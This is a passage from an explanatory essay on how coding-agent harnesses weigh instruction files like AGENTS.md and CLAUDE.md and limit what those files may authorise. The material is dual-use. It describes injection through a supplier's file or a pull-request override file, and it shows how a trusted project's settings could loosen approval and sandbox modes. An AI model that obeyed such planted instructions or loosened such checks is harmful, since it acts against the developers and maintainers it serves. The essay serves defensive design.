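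OpenAI clarified this kind of implicit delegation in October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no further change to it in the December 2025 and August 2026 editions, though both editions contained small edits that the notes don't list. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI also saw improvement on the chain of command. Those rates cover the whole document, including tone, so they are weak evidence about instruction files. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

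Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement, giving Claude mostly factors to weigh and few fixed rules. Claude should act on instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. It should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool output as information, not as orders. For example, if a user shares an e-mail that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there and then act on what the user wants.

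A supplier is not a principal under this definition, and neither are the maintainers, unless one of them is the user. Yet Claude Code delivers a project's CLAUDE.md in a user message, with an instruction to follow it exactly. The two are consistent if we assume the user wants the file followed, but then the file's authority comes from the user, not from whoever wrote it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

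### A repository's file has borrowed authority

A developer who asks for a change normally wants the agent to follow the project's conventions and can't type them all into the chat. An instruction file supplies those conventions, so treating it as mere data would defeat its purpose. But the developer may never have read the file, and the next update can change it. If the agent treats the file as the developer's own words, it gives the developer's authority to everyone who has edited the file.

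Delegation is a better model than either. The file's instructions apply to matters the developer would expect such a file to cover, such as build commands and formatting. They can't override the instructions of the person who delegated the authority, or expand the file's own authority. OpenAI has a similar rule for what it calls the scope of autonomy, the range of actions that the user and the assistant have agreed on. Only the original user or developer can approve expanding it.

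Another example in the Model Spec shows how narrow a delegation can be. A company tells its customer service bot to adapt its style to a customer's saved preferences but to ignore anything in them that affects substance. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each reply and any shipping discount the customer requests. The bot should thank the customer and refuse the discount. By the same logic, an agent could adopt the supplier's indentation and still ask the developer before adding a package.

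Harnesses make this harder by hiding the delegation. Codex gives the user role to an AGENTS.md that it loads at launch, and the Model Spec gives unquoted text in a user message the user's full authority. If the model finds the same file by itself, the text has only the authority that the user has implicitly delegated. OpenAI wants models to recognise outside text pasted into a message without quotation marks and treat it as quoted. Having the harness mark the text would be more reliable, since the harness can identify the file it came from.

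Delegation also depends on the model correctly inferring what the developer would have wanted from a file the developer may never have opened, and a well-written malicious file will look like part of the task. Maintainers might reasonably prefer a cruder rule whose results they can predict.

### Why a role is poor evidence of authorship

A role is good evidence of who wrote something if only one party can write to the channel it labels. In OpenAI's scheme, only OpenAI can supply system-level instructions, and CSS can rank style sheets by origin because a web page can't add rules to the user's style sheet. But in a repository, maintainers, contributors, suppliers and build tools all write to the same folders, and the harness gives their files the same label.

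OpenAI also describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", and the application decides what goes there, so the role was never reserved for text from users. The formal model that Li and colleagues use to compare harnesses describes each source by its content, role and scope (whether the text applies to one session, one project or everything the user does), but not by its author. This fairly reflects what the harnesses themselves track.

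There is still a good case for ranking instructions by role. The harness can assign roles without identifying anyone, and text on a web page can't change the role of the message that delivers it. Companies have spent years training their models to use roles, but nobody seems to have trained one to rank instructions by author. Authorship can also mislead, as when the worm reached Microsoft's repository through a known contributor's stolen account.

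Roles are useful for giving web pages and command output the lowest precedence, but they are little help when instruction files conflict, because those files usually have the same role. They can't distinguish the maintainers' instructions from the supplier's.

### Ways to record who stands behind a file

Git's history doesn't reliably identify an author, because the name on a change comes from the person's settings, where anyone can enter someone else's name. Git also supports cryptographic signatures, which show that the holder of a particular key made the change. In the three-file example, neither would identify the supplier. A maintainer probably copied the supplier's code into vendor/payments, so Git's history would give the maintainer's name for every file there, and a signature would only confirm it.

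It is easier to establish who approved a text than who wrote it. On GitHub, maintainers can list the owners of particular files or folders in a CODEOWNERS file and require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change to them. A team can use this to require a named person's approval for every new or edited AGENTS.md, even in a pull request with hundreds of other files. GitHub reads the list from the branch that would receive the change, so contributors can't make themselves owners in the same pull request.

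Automated reviews can use the same principle. A pull request has a target branch, which holds the version the maintainers have accepted, and a source branch with the contributor's changes. If the harness loads instruction files only from the target branch, the contributor can't supply the reviewer's instructions. GitHub has documented this behaviour for Copilot's code review. Loading files this way would probably have stopped the attack in which Li and colleagues added an override file to a pull request, because Codex would have kept the maintainers' security requirements. The model would still see the override file, but only as part of the change under review. The protection ends when the pull request is merged, because the contributor's file then becomes part of the target branch.

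A harness can also use a hash to tie an approval to exact contents, as direnv does for scripts and Codex does for hooks. An Internet-Draft published by the IETF, which develops internet standards, proposes a more elaborate scheme for agents in general. The user signs a "delegation receipt" with a private key, and the receipt includes a hash of the instructions from the operator, the organisation that runs the agent. The agent must verify the receipt before it takes any action, and a tamper-evident log keeps a record. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, so this is a proposal rather than a standard. The scheme also binds the operator, not the author of a file in a repository. Extending it to AGENTS.md would require a new signature for every small edit.

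Li and colleagues propose a more modest measure, a "context manifest". Each vendor would publish a list of the sources its harness loads, with each source's role and scope and the logic for combining them, much as software companies publish lists of the components in their products. Users can't easily work this out themselves. The researchers verified between 15 and 41 sources per harness, and listing those of Codex and Gemini CLI by hand took them 40 hours. Their tool found 28 of the 30 sources they had listed for Codex and 38 of the 42 for Gemini CLI, so outsiders could probably check a vendor's manifest fairly easily. The manifest would show administrators which folders can feed text into a high-ranking role, but not who wrote that text.

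| Measure | Status | What it would reveal about the supplier's file |
|---|---|---|
| Signed changes | In use for code; no known use in ranking instruction files | Which maintainer copied it in |
| Required owner review | In use on GitHub, if a team turns it on | That a named person accepted it |
| Loading from the target branch | In use for Copilot's code review | That it was already in the project before the change under review |
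| Approval of exact contents | In use for direnv scripts and Codex hooks; only an idea for prose files | That nobody has edited it since the approval |
| Delegation receipt | Proposed | Nothing, unless someone extends it to repository files |
| Context manifest | Proposed | Which role the harness gives it, and when |

### The three files, ranked by author

Suppose the harness knew all three authors and ranked the developer first, the maintainers second and the supplier third.

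| Question | Nearest-file rule | Ranking by author |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent add a dependency without asking? | Probably yes, because the supplier's file is nearest | No, because the developer wants to be asked |
| Should it run the tests in vendor/payments? | No, because the supplier's file is nearest | Yes, because the maintainers want the full suite |

The first answer is clearly better than the nearest-file rule's, and it would be the same whichever folder the developer started the agent in. The second is more doubtful. If the payment tests need an account that only the supplier holds, they will fail, and the agent may waste time trying to repair code that works. The supplier knew this but the maintainers may not have, so ranking by author discards knowledge that the nearest-file rule would have used.

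The maintainers could solve this by stating in the root file that the supplier decides how to test its own folder. The supplier's authority would then come from the maintainers, who are entitled to give it, and would cover only tests. A list like CODEOWNERS could do this for many folders at once. Folders would still matter, but the maintainers would decide what the instructions in each one may control.

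Distance would still be useful for choosing between files by the same author, since the nearer one is probably a deliberate exception. CSS follows roughly this order, comparing origin before specificity.

Putting the developer above the maintainers on every subject is harder to justify. The developer is entitled to decide what happens on their own computer, including whether a new dependency runs there. But if the personal file said "never run slow tests", the same ranking would let any contributor ignore the maintainers' conditions for accepting a change. The maintainers should prevail on those conditions, since they have to live with the result. The ranking would therefore have to depend on the subject, which the model has to work out for itself when instructions are written in prose.

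Some files have more than one author. A tool such as Next.js may have written one block of the maintainers' file, and an AI agent may have written another. A harness that ranks whole files would give both blocks the maintainers' authority. This seems acceptable if a maintainer reviewed the text, but less so if the tool added it during a build.

Ranking by author also only settles conflicts between instructions. If the developer deleted the personal file, nothing would conflict with the supplier's permission to add dependencies, so it would still apply. To prevent that, someone has to decide in advance that a supplier can't grant that permission.

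## Can the harness limit what an instruction file is able to authorise?

The supplier's permission to add dependencies matters only if the agent can install packages, and the harness controls that. Every command the model requests goes through the harness, which can refuse it or ask the developer first, whatever the instruction files contain. Claude Code and Codex both do this with permission rules. These rules are fairly hard to bypass with prose instructions but easier to bypass with a project's own settings files, and they can't be used to assess the code the agent writes.

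### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code for the computer) in a folder called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in the same folder, so the staff gave it a licence to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler's licence covered that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

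The code that wrote the debugging output was correct. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the folder's other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole folder would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. It needed the company's permission to write the statistics, but it should have used only the user's permissions to write the debugging output.

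A coding agent that runs with all the developer's permissions is in much the same position. If it adds a package because of the supplier's file, it uses the developer's right to install software on behalf of a supplier who has no rights on that computer. The agent's case is arguably worse, because a model receives everyone's text in one prompt, whereas Tymshare's programmers knew which input came from the user.

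Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to specify whose authority it was using for each request. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the changes spread through the system. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give the compiler.

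For an agent, the simplest equivalent is to grant only the permissions the task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this the principle of least privilege and recommends it because it limits the damage from an accident or error. An agent that only has to fix a rounding error in vendor/payments needs to edit files there and run tests, but not to install anything.

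Two of their other principles are useful for judging the harnesses. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. Under complete mediation, a system checks every access, which requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A harness can check each command and identify the model as its source, but it can't determine which sentence in which file led the model to request it.

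### What the harness enforces

Anthropic advises administrators to put blocked commands and sandbox requirements in settings, which Claude Code enforces. It recommends CLAUDE.md, which only guides the model, for coding style and data-handling reminders. Other vendors seem to be moving in the same direction. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that rules about the agent's behaviour were moving out of the prompt and into configuration.

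A permission rule in Claude Code names a tool and, optionally, a pattern for the commands or files it covers. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific it is. If one rule denies every command for Amazon's cloud service and another allows the service's harmless command for listing stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing command. CSS and the nearest-file rule would usually favour the narrower instruction.

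Codex has a similar order for its rules on running commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI ranks the decisions, from most to least restrictive, as forbidden, prompt and allow, and Codex applies the most restrictive match. If the model chains several simple commands together, Codex checks each one separately, so a forbidden command can't get through by being chained to an allowed one.

Putting "ask" before "allow" is a design choice. *Permissions*, which covers Docker's own agent tool, gives the order as deny, allow, ask, so a matching allow rule overrides an ask rule. That order would suit someone who wants few interruptions, but it would be wrong for the developer in the example.

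According to Anthropic, Claude Code's deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts and even when a hook has approved the call. However, users can install a kind of add-on called a mod, which can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. By default, Anthropic prevents this only on computers with managed settings or for people signed in with a Team or Enterprise account.

Rules about shell commands are also weaker than they look, because Claude Code compares the rule with the text of the command, and the same program can often be started with different text. Anthropic says such a rule isn't a security boundary. If an allow rule fails to match, the developer gets an extra question, but if a deny rule fails to match, the command may run, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder describe.

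For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends the sandbox, where the operating system restricts what a command can reach, regardless of how the model writes it. However, a University of Vermont guide warns staff that in Claude Code's sandbox, permission to read a path overrides a ban on reading it, and Claude Code merges the rules from all levels, so users can widen their own access. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that accepts only their own list of readable paths.

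### Can a project loosen the developer's settings?

For ordinary settings, Anthropic lists five levels, from highest to lowest: managed settings, the command line, the developer's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings and the developer's general settings. As with instruction files in several tools, the developer's general settings rank below the project's.

Permission rules don't follow the usual order of precedence between settings levels, because Claude Code merges the lists of rules from different levels. It then checks deny rules first, ask rules second and allow rules last. A user's ask rule therefore overrides a project's allow rule, even though user settings have the lowest precedence. A project's deny and ask rules apply even before the user has trusted the folder, since they can only restrict the agent.

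A project can still loosen anything the developer has left at the default. In the standard mode, Claude Code asks before running most commands, but an allow rule in a trusted project lets the commands it covers run without asking. On/off settings also follow the five levels. If a developer turns off all hooks in their general settings, a project can turn them back on. The developer can prevent this for a single run by turning hooks off on the command line, which outranks the project.

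Codex gives projects more control over settings. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex reads a settings file from each folder between the project root and the working directory, and the file closest to the working directory takes precedence. This applies the same nearest-file rule to settings that the harness enforces. Codex loads these files only in trusted projects, where they override the user's own defaults, as OpenAI's *Config basics* also explains.

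Codex ignores some settings when they come from a project, including those that redirect login details or run notification commands. The published list doesn't include the approval policy or the sandbox mode. OpenAI explains that the "never" approval policy stops Codex from pausing for approval, and that one sandbox mode gives it full access to the computer. OpenAI doesn't say so, but the list implies that a supplier's settings file could loosen both settings if the developer trusted the repository and started Codex in vendor/payments.

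| Developer's setting | Can a trusted project loosen it? |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: a deny or ask rule | No |
| Claude Code: the usual question before a command, with no rule of the developer's own | Yes, with an allow rule |
| Claude Code: all hooks turned off in general settings | Yes |
| Claude Code: the permission mode | Not to the mode that skips prompts, nor to the one where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user |
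| Codex: a rule that forbids a command or asks first | No |
| Codex: the approval policy and sandbox mode | Apparently yes, unless an administrator has limited the choices |

### Managed settings

Administrators can close most of these gaps. In Claude Code, managed settings override every other level, and one of them makes the harness ignore all permission rules from users and projects. For a few settings, a stricter value set at a lower level also takes effect. For example, if an organisation caps how much effort the model puts into a task, a developer can set a lower cap, but nobody can set a higher one.

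Codex separates defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they can't. A requirement might limit the approval policy to two values. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, if a setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and tells the user. That should stop a supplier's settings file from setting the policy to "never" where that value isn't permitted. Administrators can also add command rules to the requirements, but these can only forbid a command or require a prompt, not grant permission.

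Both systems can silently fail to apply a policy. Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy, it carries on without them. Under fail-safe defaults, it would stop or fall back to strict settings. OpenAI presumably doesn't want a network fault to stop a company's programmers from working, but an administrator may not expect Codex to run without the requirements. In Claude Code, if an organisation delivers policies by two routes, the harness by default takes most settings from the higher-ranked source and ignores the other without warning.

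Developers who work alone have no administrator, but both tools also read managed files from a system folder. A developer with administrator rights on their own computer could write such a file.

### Deny-overrides and AllowOverride

Many of these rules follow one principle, that a lower layer may tighten a restriction but not loosen it. Suppose allow counts as 0, ask as 1 and deny as 2, and that *n* layers, from the broadest to the nearest, give the decisions *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. The two approaches then produce:

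- Nearest-file rule: *d*ₙ
- Strictest rule wins: max(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

Adding a layer can never lower the maximum, and the order of the layers doesn't affect it. Starting the agent in a different folder could still change which rules load, but it couldn't cancel a restriction the developer had already set.

This is called deny-overrides in access-control languages. XACML, a standard from the industry body OASIS for writing access policies, includes it as one of several ways to combine rules. Under deny-overrides, a request is denied if any applicable rule denies it, even if others permit it. Policy authors can instead choose permit-overrides or use the result of the first applicable rule.

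Deny-overrides settles conflicts but does nothing when only one layer has a rule. If the supplier allows package installation and no other layer has a rule about it, the maximum is 0 and the installation goes ahead. The same problem arose when the developer deleted their personal instruction file.

Apache, a widely used web server, handles this better. A folder on an Apache server can contain a .htaccess file with settings for that folder and everything below it, and a nearer file overrides those higher up. Customers who share a server can use these files to configure their own websites, but the server's administrator decides which kinds of settings the files may change, through a directive called AllowOverride. The administrator might let a folder's file set password protection and nothing else. If a .htaccess file contains a forbidden setting, Apache by default returns an error instead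 of the page. Since version 2.4, AllowOverride has defaulted to "None", which means Apache doesn't read the files at all.

AllowOverride keeps the convenience of the nearest-file rule within limits that someone else has set in advance. Git's protected configuration works on a similar principle, though Git's developers choose the settings, and "!important" in CSS lets a user lock individual values. In the table below, the default is to ask, and the last column assumes an upper layer has ruled that suppliers may restrict installation but not permit it:

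| Developer's rule on installing packages | Supplier's rule | Nearest-file rule | Deny-overrides | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| None | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| Deny | Allow | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Once the developer trusts the project, Claude Code's permission rules behave like the deny-overrides column. The second row is where that falls short.

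Apache can enforce its limits because each setting belongs to a known category. Prose instructions have no such categories, so a harness can enforce limits this way only on settings files and on the commands that the model requests.

### Tracking where the text came from

Permission rules treat a command the same way regardless of what prompted it. If the developer asks for a new package, and the supplier's instruction file later leads the agent to add another, the harness receives two similar requests. Integrity labels are one way to tell them apart.

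Kenneth Biba of the research organisation MITRE described such labels in a 1977 report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. He assigned each program and piece of data a level of trustworthiness. Under his strict policy, a program can't read data below its own level or change data above it. Under a softer policy, a program can read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read.

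The strict policy would prevent a trusted agent from opening the supplier's code. The softer policy would let the agent read the code, then require approval for sensitive actions such as installing packages. But the agent would keep the lower trust level for the rest of the session, so reading one file in vendor/payments could lead to approval requests for unrelated work in src/billing.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that avoids this by using two models. The first reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted text, such as a date from an e-mail, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks it against security policies before every tool call, so text in an e-mail can change the date but can't add a step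 to the program.

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, with attacks hidden in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of these tasks with provable security, slightly fewer than the 84% completed by an agent without the defence. This security doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system closer to Biba's softer policy. FIDES labels data for trustworthiness and secrecy. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store it in a variable that the planning model doesn't see. The planner can pass the variable along, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the text, without lowering its own trust level. A policy can then allow consequential actions only when untrusted text hasn't influenced the plan. On AgentDojo, hiding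 text this way let the agent complete a wider range of tasks under such policies.

Neither result is about coding agents, since AgentDojo has no coding tasks. The approach would also be harder to apply to coding, because CaMeL's first model writes its program in advance from the request alone and can't read the code or the test output. A programmer who asks for a bug fix usually doesn't know which files are involved, and the next step often depends on an error message.

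Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, criticise the system for assuming that the user's prompt is trustworthy, for leaving out some indirect leaks and for the cost of running two models. The first criticism is the most serious for instruction files because Codex and Claude Code deliver them in the user role, so a direct copy of CaMeL's design could treat the supplier's text as part of the trusted request. To prevent this, the harness would have to label each file separately and have a basis for trusting the maintainers' file more than the supplier's, which again requires knowing who is responsible for each text.

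Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of approving exceptions.

### The three files under these rules

A developer who uses Claude Code could move "ask before adding a dependency" from their personal instruction file into their general settings as two ask rules. One covers the usual commands for installing packages. The other covers edits to the file that lists the project's dependencies, because the agent could add a package there without running an installer.

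If the model follows the supplier's instruction and tries to install a package, the harness still prompts the developer for approval. An allow rule in a supplier's settings file wouldn't remove the prompt either, because ask rules take precedence over allow rules. Claude Code would read that file only if the developer started it in vendor/payments. The prompt would remain even if the developer deleted the personal instruction file.

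The protection is incomplete. The rule might miss an installation command in an unusual form, and it would miss a script that changes the dependency list by itself. The second ask rule would also interrupt the developer over harmless edits to that list.

Without an ask rule, Claude Code would still ask the developer for permission in the standard mode. But many people answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that Claude Code then saves an allow rule, which for a shell command normally applies throughout the repository. A developer who chose this option for a package they wanted in March might not be asked about the supplier's package in June, because the saved rule covers the command whether or not the developer requested it.

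The instructions about tests are harder to enforce because skipping the tests isn't an action that a deny rule can block. A hook could run the full suite before the agent finishes, or the maintainers could run it on their own server before accepting the change. Both would work whatever the supplier's file contained.

| Instruction | What the harness can enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
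| Developer: ask before adding a dependency | A question before known installation commands and edits to the dependency list | Unusual commands and scripts |
| Maintainers: run the full test suite before finishing | A hook that runs the tests | Whether the agent fixes a failure properly |
| Supplier: add dependencies without asking | Nothing to enforce; the developer's ask rule still applies | The model may still choose packages the supplier prefers |
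| Supplier: skip the tests here | Nothing to enforce; the hook still runs them | Failures in tests that only the supplier can run |

### What the limits cost

Nested files often change commands for good reason, as in OpenAI's example, where the payments folder has its own test command. If the harness rejected every command that came from a nested file, the agent would run the wrong tests in that folder. If it prompted the developer to approve each one, the developer would soon stop reading the prompts. The maintainers could approve the payments command in advance, as Apache administrators do with AllowOverride, but they would have to do this for every folder and keep the list of approved commands up to date.

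Letting lower layers only tighten restrictions also prevents legitimate exceptions. Suppose the maintainers deny network access for the whole project, but the payment tests have to contact a test server. In Claude Code, even a narrow allow rule for that server can't override the ban, so the maintainers would have to rewrite the ban. In a large company, that could mean waiting for a central team to change a managed file.

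Even a perfect set of permissions wouldn't stop an agent from writing bad code. When the agent in NVIDIA's test added a delay to the developer's program, it used only permissions it needed for the task. A harness can check which file the agent edits, but it can't tell from the file's name whether the new lines belong there. CaMeL has a similar limit, because Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the content of a text, such as a misleading summary of an e-mail. This exclusion matters for coding agents because the text they produce is their product.
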